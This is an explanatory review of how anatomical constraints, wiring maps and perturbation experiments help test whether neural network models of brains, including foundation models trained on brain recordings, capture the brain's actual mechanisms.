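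Its images have a resolution of 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres, fine enough to show synapses, but the tracing software sometimes joins pieces of two different neurons, which creates false connections. In the uncorrected map, more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons appeared to share at least four synapses. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* reports that an automatic correction program identified about 97% of these pairs as false connections of this kind. Real connections this strong are rare, so errors make up an unusually large share of the apparent ones, and the 97% figure doesn't apply to the map as a whole. People have proofread only some of the neurons.

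The synapse-level data for humans are samples of about a cubic millimetre, or one-millionth of a brain, as Jain and Lichtman (2026) point out in *From Pixels to Minds*. These samples have already revealed unexpected structures, including axons that form knots.

The only wiring maps of the whole living human brain come from diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can estimate the routes of large bundles of fibres. The adult maps that Bertamini and colleagues used divide the brain into 83 regions, each containing many millions of neurons. They show roughly how strongly two regions are connected, but not which way the signals travel or whether they excite or inhibit. The software can also miss real routes or produce false ones, especially where bundles cross.

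Estimates of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain range from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping technology, adapted figures from a Wellcome Trust report to estimate that mapping one with electron microscopy would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, mostly for human proofreading. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a newer estimate of about $100 million over five years. It assumes that researchers will swell the tissue to twenty times its size, so that light microscopes can image it, and label neurons with protein "barcodes" that help software match their fragments. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, suggest that a map could soon cost closer to $30 million. The low figures are projections, since nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

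Modellers also need recordings of neurons, which even a cheap map would not provide. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of large brains to become feasible, but they expect recordings of individual neurons to cover only part of such a brain for the foreseeable future.

### Copying the layout of the visual system

The coarsest constraint is the order of the brain's areas. CORnet image-recognition networks follow this order, with four stages that correspond to the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and inferotemporal cortex. They also have recurrent connections within stages. Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026) report in *Functional Whole-Brain Models* that these networks predicted neural activity and behaviour well and could do as much as far deeper networks.

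This shows that a short hierarchy with recurrent connections is a workable design. It doesn't establish that the brain uses the same recurrent connections, because CORnet-S sometimes scored highest in Han and colleagues' tests even when the target network had none.

VOneNet constrains only the first stage. It puts a fixed model of V1 in front of an otherwise ordinary network. The V1 model has filters that respond to edges at particular angles, and it adds random noise like that of real neurons. In Han and colleagues' comparison, networks with built-in properties of V1 neurons stood out only in predicting V1, so a realistic first stage doesn't seem to make the later stages more realistic, at least by this measure.

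Researchers can also match the relative sizes of brain areas in a network. Senden and colleagues describe a model of the frontal and parietal cortex in which the number of units in each area depended on measured cell counts. After the model learned to manipulate objects, its lateral prefrontal area specialised in planning and its premotor area in sequences of movements. Nobody had assigned these roles, which makes the result more interesting than a similarity score. Still, a different network might develop the same division of roles for other reasons.

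### Measured connections between areas

In monkeys, researchers can inject a tracer into one brain area and count the labelled neurons in the areas that project to it. Unlike diffusion MRI, this shows the direction of each connection.

In *Bio-instantiated recurrent neural networks*, Goulas, Damicelli and Hilgetag built recurrent networks from the connections between areas in human and monkey brains. They gave each area four neurons and connected each neuron to 80% of the neurons in every area that its own area connected to. They trained the networks to recall sequences of numbers and to recognise a number from several steps earlier. The networks learned no better than randomly wired ones. But four neurons can't represent the circuits inside an area, so the experiment mainly shows that large-scale wiring by itself gives no advantage on these tasks.

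Other models use measured connections to explain how activity arises. Senden and colleagues describe a model of 30 areas of macaque cortex that can hold an item in memory through activity spread across several areas, without training on the task. The model also includes measured differences in excitability between areas, so its memory doesn't come from the wiring alone.

Wang (2026), in *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, discusses a similar model of an experiment in which monkeys report whether they saw a faint stimulus. Averaged over many trials in which the animal reports a stimulus that wasn't there, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex appears to rise gradually. The model predicts that activity jumps suddenly in each trial, but at different times. If it jumps from 0 to 1 after 100 milliseconds in one trial, 200 in a second and 300 in a third, the average climbs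 in three steps, and with hundreds of trials it becomes a smooth ramp. Recordings from single trials could show whether real activity jumps in this way.

These models do not learn their tasks through training. Wang also describes a model network of macaque brain areas that learned to compare two shapes separated by a delay, while the connections between its areas stayed close to the tracing data. Wang calls it a "baby step" towards combining the two approaches.

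### Human connectomes as fixed networks

Researchers usually test human diffusion-MRI maps with reservoir computing, which *Connectome-based reservoir computing with the conn2res toolbox* (Suárez, Mihalik and colleagues, 2024) explains. The connectome serves as a recurrent network with fixed connections, called the reservoir. An input sets off activity in the reservoir, and training adjusts only the final weights that turn this activity into an answer. Because training does not change the reservoir, a difference in performance between two reservoirs must come from their fixed properties.

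Bertamini and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which a network wired like a human connectome retained past inputs better than 1,000 rewired versions when the networks operated at the border between stable and chaotic activity. Away from that border, the rewired versions did better unless the researchers accounted for wiring cost.

Because rewiring also changes which connections are strong, Bertamini and colleagues separated that effect from the effect of the wiring itself. Let s be the real network's score, μ the average score of the rewired networks and σ their standard deviation. Let s̄ be the average score of the real wiring after its weights have been redistributed by the same rule as in the rewired networks. Then

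(s − μ)/σ = (s̄ − μ)/σ + (s − s̄)/σ.

The left side is the advantage researchers usually report. The first term on the right is the effect of the wiring, and the second is the effect of where the weights are.

They applied this to 200 adult connectomes on a task in which a network imitates a system whose output depends on its last ten steps. With one common way of rewiring, the reported advantage was 0.98 standard deviations, of which 0.70 came from the wiring and 0.28 (28%) from the placement of the weights. With two other rules for assigning weights to the rewired networks, placement accounted for 56% and 75% of the advantage. The remaining effect of the wiring was small but statistically significant in 157 of the 200 people.

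They also tested connectomes from 524 newborns, some born as early as 23 weeks into pregnancy. The wiring had a clear advantage at every gestational age, and age explained less than 2% of the variation. But small-world networks, in which most connections link neighbours and a few are long-range shortcuts, did as well as the newborn connectomes or better when they had the same size and set of weights. A reservoir may therefore benefit from a general pattern that many networks share rather than from the particular wiring of a human brain.

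The effect also depends on how researchers train the final weights. Increasing a penalty on large weights almost eliminated the newborns' advantage over one kind of rewired network, but reduced their advantage over another kind much less. *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs* reports that, in the stable regime, randomised networks with nested groups of regions remembered more than the real connectome.

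Diffusion MRI maps don't show whether one brain region excites or suppresses another, which may limit models built from them. *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* reports that reservoir networks based on mammalian connectomes had greater computational capacity when regions could suppress one another.

Reservoirs may still be useful for comparing people. *Computational memory capacity predicts aging and cognitive decline* reports that the memory capacity of reservoirs built from 636 people's connectomes was associated with the people's age and cognitive performance. This suggests that the connectomes contain useful information about individuals, but it doesn't show that people remember the way the reservoirs do, because ageing could affect both nerve fibres and memory.

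### Wiring length and data from mouse cortex

A network can also have a cost for long connections, even without a wiring map. Modellers give each unit a position and add a penalty to the training error:

λ · Σ |wᵢⱼ| · dᵢⱼ.

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of a connection, dᵢⱼ is the distance between its two units, and λ sets how much distance matters. A connection with a weight of 0.5 between units 4 millimetres apart adds as much to the penalty as one with a weight of 2 between units 1 millimetre apart. According to Shakiba and colleagues, earlier networks trained with spatial penalties performed their tasks well and developed sparse, modular, small-world connections like those in brains. A limit on wiring could explain some general features of brain anatomy. But Bertamini and colleagues' networks were small-world without being models of a brain, so sharing these features with brains is weak evidence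 of a shared mechanism.

Shakiba and colleagues replaced the artificial positions with those of real neurons from MICrONS. They also set the networks' starting weights from correlations between the neurons' recorded activity. Their penalty took account of both the distance between two units and how easily signals could travel between them through the whole network.

They trained networks of 312 units on three tasks. In the first, a network had to select a direction by combining a goal and a choice, which were presented with a delay between them. In the second, it had to identify the main direction in a noisy stimulus. In the third, it had to respond to one stimulus and withhold its response to another. The table gives average accuracy over 20 runs. All the networks except those in the first row had the same kind of distance penalty.

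| Starting weights | Positions | Selecting a direction | Noisy stimulus | Respond or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 63% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Random | Artificial grid | 62% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Random | Real neurons | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| From recorded activity | Real neurons | 92% | 87% | 95% |
| From recorded activity, then shuffled | Real neurons | 95% | 87% | 95% |

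Guessing would score 50% on the last two tasks. Real positions helped a lot on those tasks in this comparison, but with other versions of the penalty, networks with random weights stayed at 50% even with real positions. The starting weights had the largest and most consistent effect. They were enough for a network with an artificial grid and a different penalty to reach at least 86% on every task.

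In the last row, shuffling the weights among pairs of neurons did not reduce accuracy, so the gain did not depend on which neurons had correlated activity. Drawing new values at random from the same overall distribution did reduce accuracy, so it is unclear what makes the original weights useful. These weights came from activity, not synapses, so their benefit is not evidence that the wiring map is useful. The ordinary networks might also have improved with different random starting weights or more than the ten passes through the data that each network received.

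The study measured how well the networks learned and what connections they developed. It offers a way to make training easier, but it did not test whether the networks predicted activity in the mouse's brain, so it provides little evidence that the trained networks work like mouse cortex.

### Separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons

Modellers can enforce Dale's law, the rule that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, by requiring each unit's outgoing weights to be all positive or all negative.

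Including distinct cell types in a network lets researchers test what each type does. Wang describes a network with excitatory cells and three types of inhibitory cell that learned to sort cards by shape or colour, using feedback to work out when the rule had changed. Silencing the inhibitory type that acts on other neurons' input branches reduced the network's performance to chance. Ordinary networks have no such cells, so researchers could not use them to predict the effect of silencing this type.

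Networks with the same architecture, including realistic cell types, can still solve a task in different ways, and their earlier training can affect how similar they are to a brain. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory units to control a simulated arm. Some networks first practised reaching between many different points. This made their activity more similar to that of monkey motor cortex in two tasks but less similar in a third, where the arm had to reach two targets in sequence.

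### Predicting the effects of silencing a brain area

The best test of these constraints in a mammal comes from Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. They fitted recurrent networks to recordings of normal activity, then tested whether the networks could predict what happens when light activates or silences part of the circuit.

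The first tests used simulations in which the connections were already known. If two brain areas, A and B, always become active together, recordings may not show whether A only drives B or B also sends signals back to A. Silencing B can distinguish these possibilities, because A's activity should change only if A receives signals from B.

The researchers built one circuit of each kind, with 250 spiking neurons in each area. Corresponding neurons in the two circuits had almost identical average activity, and both circuits responded to a stimulus in about half of the trials. For each circuit, the researchers fitted a generic network, in which any unit could excite or inhibit any other, and a biological network with four constraints:

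- Each neuron only excites or only inhibits its targets.
- Inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area.
- A penalty keeps connections between areas sparse.
- Neurons communicate by spikes.

On new trials without any intervention, the generic networks fitted slightly better than the biological networks. The researchers then activated or silenced area B, which they had never done during training. The generic networks' predicted response rates were off by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the biological networks. When B was silenced, the generic networks responded in every trial. In the circuits they were meant to copy, silencing B changed the response rate by at most 3 percentage points.

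Next, the researchers removed the biological constraints one at a time. The table shows how far each network's activity in area A was from the original circuit's during the interventions (lower is better).

| Network | Circuit without feedback | Circuit with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All four constraints | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| No fixed excitatory or inhibitory neurons | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Inhibition can reach other areas | 0.54 | 1.19 |
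| No penalty for connections between areas | 1.37 | 0.19 |
| No spikes | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Generic | 1.15 | 1.22 |

Fixing each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory and keeping inhibition local made the clearest difference. The sparsity penalty seemed to help with one circuit, but results varied so much between networks that the improvement was not statistically significant. Spikes made no significant difference either.

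The way researchers silence an area helps explain this. They use light to activate its inhibitory neurons, which then suppress their neighbours. If a model lets the inhibitory neurons in B connect to A, silencing B will also inhibit A directly, which doesn't happen in the real circuit. The model can still fit normal activity well, because other connections can compensate for the false ones until researchers silence B.

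Sourmpis and colleagues then fitted networks of 1,500 neurons to recordings from six areas of cortex, pooled from experiments on 18 real mice. The networks also controlled a simulated jaw. In half of the trials, the mice felt one whisker move and could get water by licking after a sound one second later. Other sessions had measured how often the mice licked when light silenced one area at a particular moment.

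| | Generic network | Biological network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from normal activity | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Average error in the predicted change in licking | 21 points | 16 points |

The generic network again fitted normal activity better but predicted the interventions less accurately, so a researcher who compared only the fits would have chosen the model that was worse at predicting cause and effect. As in the simulations, most of the improvement in predicting interventions came from keeping each neuron either excitatory or inhibitory and from making inhibition local. Spikes helped only slightly, and the sparsity penalty did not seem to help. A version with the other constraints but no spikes had a distance of 0.64 from normal activity, so these constraints may reduce the accuracy of the fit only slightly.

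The improvement of 5 percentage points was statistically significant but modest, and an average error of 16 points is still large. The biological network predicted the effects of silencing well for three of the areas but underestimated them for the other three. In their reply to the reviewers, Sourmpis and colleagues explain that the sessions with interventions contain only behavioural data. The results therefore don't show whether the network correctly predicted how the mice's neurons responded.

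The constraints that helped may also be specific to this kind of intervention, which targets inhibitory cells. Precise spike timing, for example, could matter more if researchers activated a few neurons for a few milliseconds. Sourmpis and colleagues cite a related finding that, for the monkey visual system, networks predicted the effects of interventions better when their neighbouring units responded alike. Spatial constraints may therefore also bring a network's mechanism closer to the brain's, although Shakiba and colleagues found benefits only in learning and network structure.

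Modellers could add Dale's law and local inhibition to a network of human cortex now, because neither requires a connectome. Testing whether they help would be harder. Silencing chosen cells with light requires genetic engineering, so in people researchers would have to find another intervention whose effects the network could predict.

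## Would a network trained on brain recordings come to work like the brain?

Sourmpis and colleagues trained their networks on recordings of mouse cortex and used biological constraints to limit what the networks could learn. Another approach is to record as much brain activity as possible and let a flexible network learn from it, much as language models learn from huge amounts of text. Neuroscientists have borrowed the term "foundation model" for a large network that learns general patterns from many recordings and then needs little extra data to adapt to a new animal or person.

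### Two reasons to train on brain activity

If a network trained to recognise objects predicts activity in a brain area, this supports the theory that evolution shaped the area for that task. But the training does nothing to correct the remaining differences between the network and the brain. Training directly on brain recordings does, although until recently researchers had too few recordings to try it. In Weiler's interview *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, Dan Yamins, who helped develop contravariance theory, describes this strategy as a move from a theoretical science to an empirical one. He hopes that a good enough model could help doctors choose where to aim magnetic stimulation for depression, or predict the effects of a psychiatric drug.

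Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on this approach, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). In 2026, Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others released or began building foundation models of human or mouse brains. Stanford plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026). It will use fMRI and magnetoencephalography, which picks up the magnetic fields that active neurons produce, but neither method records individual neurons.

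The second reason is to make AI that thinks more like people. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) calls humans an attractive model for safe AI because people cope well with unfamiliar conditions and explore the world safely. In *WBE and DRL*, the writer Gwern discusses a method called brain imitation learning, and credits the online commentator starspawn0 with identifying it. Researchers would show the same images to many people, record their brain activity, and train a network to produce similar activity without copying any particular brain. With enough people, the network might learn what their brains have in common. Recordings could also supply information that people can't easily put into words, such as which parts of a scene matter to a driver. Gwern acknowledges that these methods may not yet match the best conventional ones.

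The forum post *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* (an "em" is an emulated mind) proposes arranging a network's modules roughly like the areas of a human brain and training it on data from brain implants. The post compares this to distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one by imitating its internal activity as well as its answers. It predicts that models trained on kind people would be safe because "they're basically copies". They would be copies only if matching a person's recorded activity also reproduced the process that generated it.

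### What the models can predict

The best-known example is a 2025 model of mouse visual cortex, described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. Andreas Tolias and colleagues recorded neurons in mice watching films, including *Mad Max*, and trained a network to predict the neurons' responses. The network could adapt to new mice with little extra data. Although it was trained on natural videos, it also predicted responses to other kinds of stimuli, such as noise patterns and coherent motion.

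This is a much harder test than predicting responses to more film clips. A network that had only learned which patterns tend to occur together in films would probably fail when those patterns disappeared. But a new image still reaches the cortex through the eyes, so the test doesn't show how the network would respond if an experimenter silenced some of its units. Networks B and C from the cat example would pass any test of this kind equally well.

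The mouse model also helped predict the neurons' cell types, the shapes of their dendrites (the branches that receive signals) and the connections between them. The model had learned only from activity, so activity must contain a good deal of information about anatomy. However, a network could describe each neuron's responses well enough to reveal the neuron's type without its own connections resembling those in the mouse's cortex.

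Predictions of human brain activity are less precise, partly because the data are less precise too. *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, a column in The Goan, describes Meta's TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI responses. On the cleanest data, its predictions correlated at about 0.4 with the responses of a group of people. For people who were not in its training data, its predictions matched the group's average response more closely than most individuals' own responses did. An individual's scan includes noise and personal quirks that an average leaves out, so this result doesn't mean that the model works more like a brain than another brain does. TRIBE v2 also roughly reproduced the results of classic experiments that locate the brain areas most responsive to faces, places and written words.

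### What happens when only some neurons are visible

Researchers can't check a brain model's mechanism against a complete description of the brain, but they can run the same kind of test on a simulated circuit. A very small circuit shows what can go wrong. Suppose a signal travels along a chain of ten hidden neurons, one per time step, and each of them excites a neuron called R. An electrode records only R, which is active for ten steps and then stops. A modeller might try to predict R's next value from its current one:

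R(t + 1) = a·R(t).

In nine of the ten steps when R is active, it is still active one step later, so the squared error is smallest when a is 9/10 = 0.9. The fitted model keeps R active through a strong connection from R to itself, which the real neuron does not have. If the chain had 100 neurons, this false connection would look even stronger, with a = 0.99.

Qian and colleagues found the same problem in the simulations described earlier, where a model fitted to 5% of the neurons in a chain turned into a line attractor. They measured how much a fitted model resembles a line attractor with the score

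log₂(τ₁/τ₂),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the model's longest and second-longest time constants. The model of a real line attractor scored 6.67, so its slowest pattern of activity lasted about 100 times as long as the next slowest. The model of the chain scored 6.13, a ratio of about 70. Other researchers have used this kind of analysis to argue that line attractors in the brain sustain states such as aggression. The simulations don't refute that claim, but they show that a chain could produce similar evidence.

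Partial recordings don't always mislead. Qian and colleagues proved that, given enough data, a model fitted to a linear circuit can't have a longer memory than the circuit if the two neurons in every pair affect each other equally. In such circuits, the model can recover a real line attractor if the attractor is precise enough and the recording covers enough of the neurons. The errors arose in circuits that pass activity mainly in one direction, as a chain does. Brains, including the fly's, have many one-way connections.

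These results raise a concern about the forum proposal, which suggests first testing distillation on artificial networks, with only a noisy and incomplete view of the teacher. In Qian and colleagues' simulations, the student could learn the wrong mechanism even when its architecture otherwise matched the teacher's. A network trained on implant data could also reproduce a kind person's recorded brain activity but make different decisions from that person in a situation the recordings didn't cover.

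### A simulated zebrafish with nothing hidden

Recording every neuron would remove this source of error, but a flexible network can still learn the wrong mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested this with a simulated zebrafish larva that turns and swims to follow moving stripes. Its visual and steering circuit has 36 units, and the researchers knew every connection. They showed its two eyes four combinations of inward and outward motion, and kept one combination out of training.

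They then had a language model write and repeatedly improve programs that predict the circuit's activity over the next 256 time steps. The best program's average error was almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods on the familiar combinations, but it did much worse on the new one.

The program's internal connections were also wrong. In the simulated fish, the neurons in one group combine signals from an earlier visual area and don't connect to each other. The program largely ignored the earlier area and relied on false connections within the group. It used the group's recent activity to predict what would happen next, which worked as long as the stimuli were familiar.

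In a second search, the researchers also gave the language model the circuit's organisation and a list of which connections existed, but not their strengths or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best program from this search had the correct relative strengths and correctly identified which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory. Its estimates of how strongly the units affect one another had an error more than 30 times smaller, and it predicted the new combination much better.

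The circuit was small, the wiring information was correct and the data included every unit, so the second search's success doesn't guarantee success with a real brain. But the first search had the same complete data and its best program still learned the wrong mechanism, so incomplete recordings can't explain its failure.

The experiment also shows why a model needs the input that drives the circuit. When Lueckmann and colleagues left out the visual input, even the true equations predicted worse than a baseline that assumed activity would stay the same. Without input, the equations predict that activity will die away, but the recorded fish was still watching moving stripes. A researcher who chose the model with the lowest error would have rejected the correct one. Recordings of real brains have the same problem whenever a smell, sound or other unrecorded input affects the neurons.

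Even a model with nearly correct connections can make poor long-range forecasts. In *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, Yu and Huang (2025) trained a student network on the activity of a teacher network of 200 neurons, and the student learned the teacher's connection strengths almost exactly. But when the teacher's activity was chaotic, the student's forecast was accurate only for a while, because chaos magnifies small errors. If errors grow tenfold every 100 milliseconds, making the initial error ten times smaller extends the forecast by only 100 milliseconds. So a failed long-range forecast is weak evidence against a model of a chaotic circuit.

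### Why perturbing a circuit helps

In the example with the hidden chain, silencing R during only the fifth step would expose the fitted model's mistake. The signal would still be travelling along the hidden neurons, so R would become active again at the sixth step. The model predicts that R would stay silent, because in the model only R's own activity keeps it active.

Some properties of a circuit have no effect at all on passive recordings. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, illustrate this with systems that can settle into either of two states. A simplified version, without noise, is

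dx/dt = x − x³ + b·u,

where x is the state of the system, u is the stimulation that an experimenter applies, and b is how sensitive the system is to it. Without stimulation, u is 0 and b disappears from the equation. The system then settles at −1 or 1, whatever the value of b.

Sustained stimulation moves the system from −1 to 1 only if b·u is greater than about 0.385. Suppose one person's brain has b = 0.6 and another's has b = 1.45. With u = 0.4, b·u is 0.24 in the first brain and 0.58 in the second, so only the second switches states. Before the stimulation, the two brains could have produced identical recordings, and more hours of passive recording would not have revealed the difference.

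García Alanis and colleagues trained one network on passive data from 60 simulated systems of this kind, and another on data that included random pulses of stimulation. They then adapted each network to 20 new systems, using a few measurements from each system. With only two to five measurements per system, the network trained with pulses predicted the effects of stimulation much better. With eight, a simple equation of the correct form, fitted to each new system alone, did about as well. The study suggests that a foundation model meant to guide brain stimulation should train on recordings that include stimulation. But the measurements were free of noise and gave the exact rate of change, so the study doesn't show that real brain recordings would be good enough. García Alanis and colleagues note that researchers usually evaluate models of human recordings on other tasks, such as filling in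 missing signals or making short forecasts.

Perturbation can also help settle disputes about how a brain makes decisions. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) compares three proposed mechanisms that can all produce the same recorded activity. In one, activity drifts back to a resting point unless new evidence keeps pushing it away. In another, a line attractor keeps a running total of the evidence. In the third, activity falls into one of two stable states, one for each choice.

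The researchers simulated each mechanism, applied random pulses to its hidden variables, and fitted models to the results. A model with flexible equations recovered all three mechanisms. A linear model recovered the first two but merged the third mechanism's two stable states into one. Perturbing the hidden variables therefore helps only if the model can represent the true mechanism.

Tolle and colleagues also proved that the hidden variables can be identified, apart from their order, scale and starting point, if for every pair of variables at least one intervention affects one and not the other. With three variables, for example, perturbing the first alone and the second alone is enough, because neither intervention affects the third. The proof assumes that each intervention completely overrides the variable it targets, which electrical stimulation of a real brain may not do.

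In simulations of the mechanism with two stable states, increasing the number of pulses from zero to about 600 raised the accuracy of the recovered hidden activity from near chance to near perfect. Pulses of varied strength worked better than identical ones. A common score, which measures how well a model reconstructs activity it has already seen, was close to perfect throughout, even when the model had the hidden activity wrong. The accuracy of forecasts made from the starting state alone was a much better guide to whether the model had recovered the hidden activity.

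Electrical stimulation makes some of these tests possible in people. Tolle and colleagues used recordings made while researchers stimulated 50 sites in the brain of an epilepsy patient with implanted electrodes. They left one site out of training and predicted the responses to stimulating it. The flexible model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.71 with the actual responses, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. This is a small demonstration, since it used ten trials from one patient and the left-out site was 3.5 millimetres from the nearest one in training. But it tests the kind of prediction that matters for treatment, and unlike silencing neurons with light in the mouse experiments, it doesn't require genetic engineering.

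### The Brunton–Mineault debate

In November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated the strategy in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. According to The Transmitter, they discussed whether a model that predicts neural responses well helps explain the brain, and whether such an explanation has to include the body. Others in the field are also divided on these questions.

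*From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) argues that successful prediction isn't enough to understand the brain. Pavlick put it more bluntly in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026): "You can't explain one black box with another black box." If researchers don't understand how the model works, they have to explain both the model and the brain.

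A correct model might also be too complicated for anyone to understand. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts foundation models with Newton's laws, which are simple enough that we can use them to explain to a child why pulling in their arms makes them spin faster on a chair. A network with millions of parameters may have no such short description. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* describes the Hodgkin–Huxley model and the ring attractor as theories compact enough for people to simulate in their heads, and points out that AI models don't have to be.

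The case for these models is that researchers can change parts of them and see what happens, in ways they can't with a brain. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) recommends treating AI models much as biologists treat laboratory animals. One way to make the models more suitable for this is brain-tuning, which adjusts a language model's internal activity to match brain activity recorded during a natural task.

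This is a good way to find hypotheses, but they still need to be tested. Experimenting on the best unconstrained zebrafish program would have suggested connections that the simulated fish does not have. That program was also hard to interpret, because its 256 internal variables didn't correspond to parts of the circuit. The program that used the wiring had a more accurate mechanism. It also followed the circuit's organisation, so a researcher could read it and form hypotheses about particular neurons.

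The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that models should take the body into account because brains and bodies evolved together and the body shapes how the brain works. In the simulated zebrafish, for example, one visual area responds five times more slowly while the fish is swimming, which helps the fish ignore the motion caused by its own tail. A model that received only the images couldn't explain why the same image sometimes produces different activity.

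However, a model can account for this without simulating a body if the movements are already known. Lueckmann and colleagues gave their programs data on when the fish was swimming. Such data isn't enough to predict the full effect of silencing a neuron that controls swimming, because the fish would then move differently, see different things and respond to them.

Adding a body to a brain model doesn't show that the model is right, either. Brunton and colleagues demonstrated this with a worm-based network that walked like a fly.

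### Combining wiring with activity

Researchers who want to emulate brains have a strong reason to map wiring as well as record activity, because they can't expect to record every neuron in a large brain. A wiring map can show how the unrecorded neurons connect to the recorded ones, and recordings can help determine the connection strengths that the map leaves out. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations suggest that even a few well-chosen recordings may help a lot.

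In the example with the hidden chain, a wiring map would show that R receives signals from ten other neurons and none from itself. The modeller could then reject the fitted model without recording the hidden neurons or silencing R. The map alone would not show how strongly each hidden neuron excites R, but the recording of R would help determine that.

Lueckmann and colleagues suggest how to apply this to real recordings. Researchers would use the wiring map to find the neurons that bring in sensory signals, give the model those neurons' recorded activity, and have it predict the activity of neurons further along. This would reduce the problem of unknown inputs. They would then test the model on new kinds of stimuli or on the effects of perturbations, rather than on data like the training data.

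A test on a real animal may soon be possible. ZAPBench, a benchmark for predicting activity across the brain of a zebrafish larva, uses recordings from a real fish, and Lueckmann and colleagues say a map of the same fish's synapses is due for release. Researchers could then compare models with and without the wiring. Unlike in the simulated fish, the recordings contain noise and the neurons also communicate outside synapses.

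No such map exists for a human brain, so foundation models of human activity can't yet use this kind of constraint. They could still use the rough layout of brain areas, as proposed in the forum post, or be trained on recordings made during stimulation.
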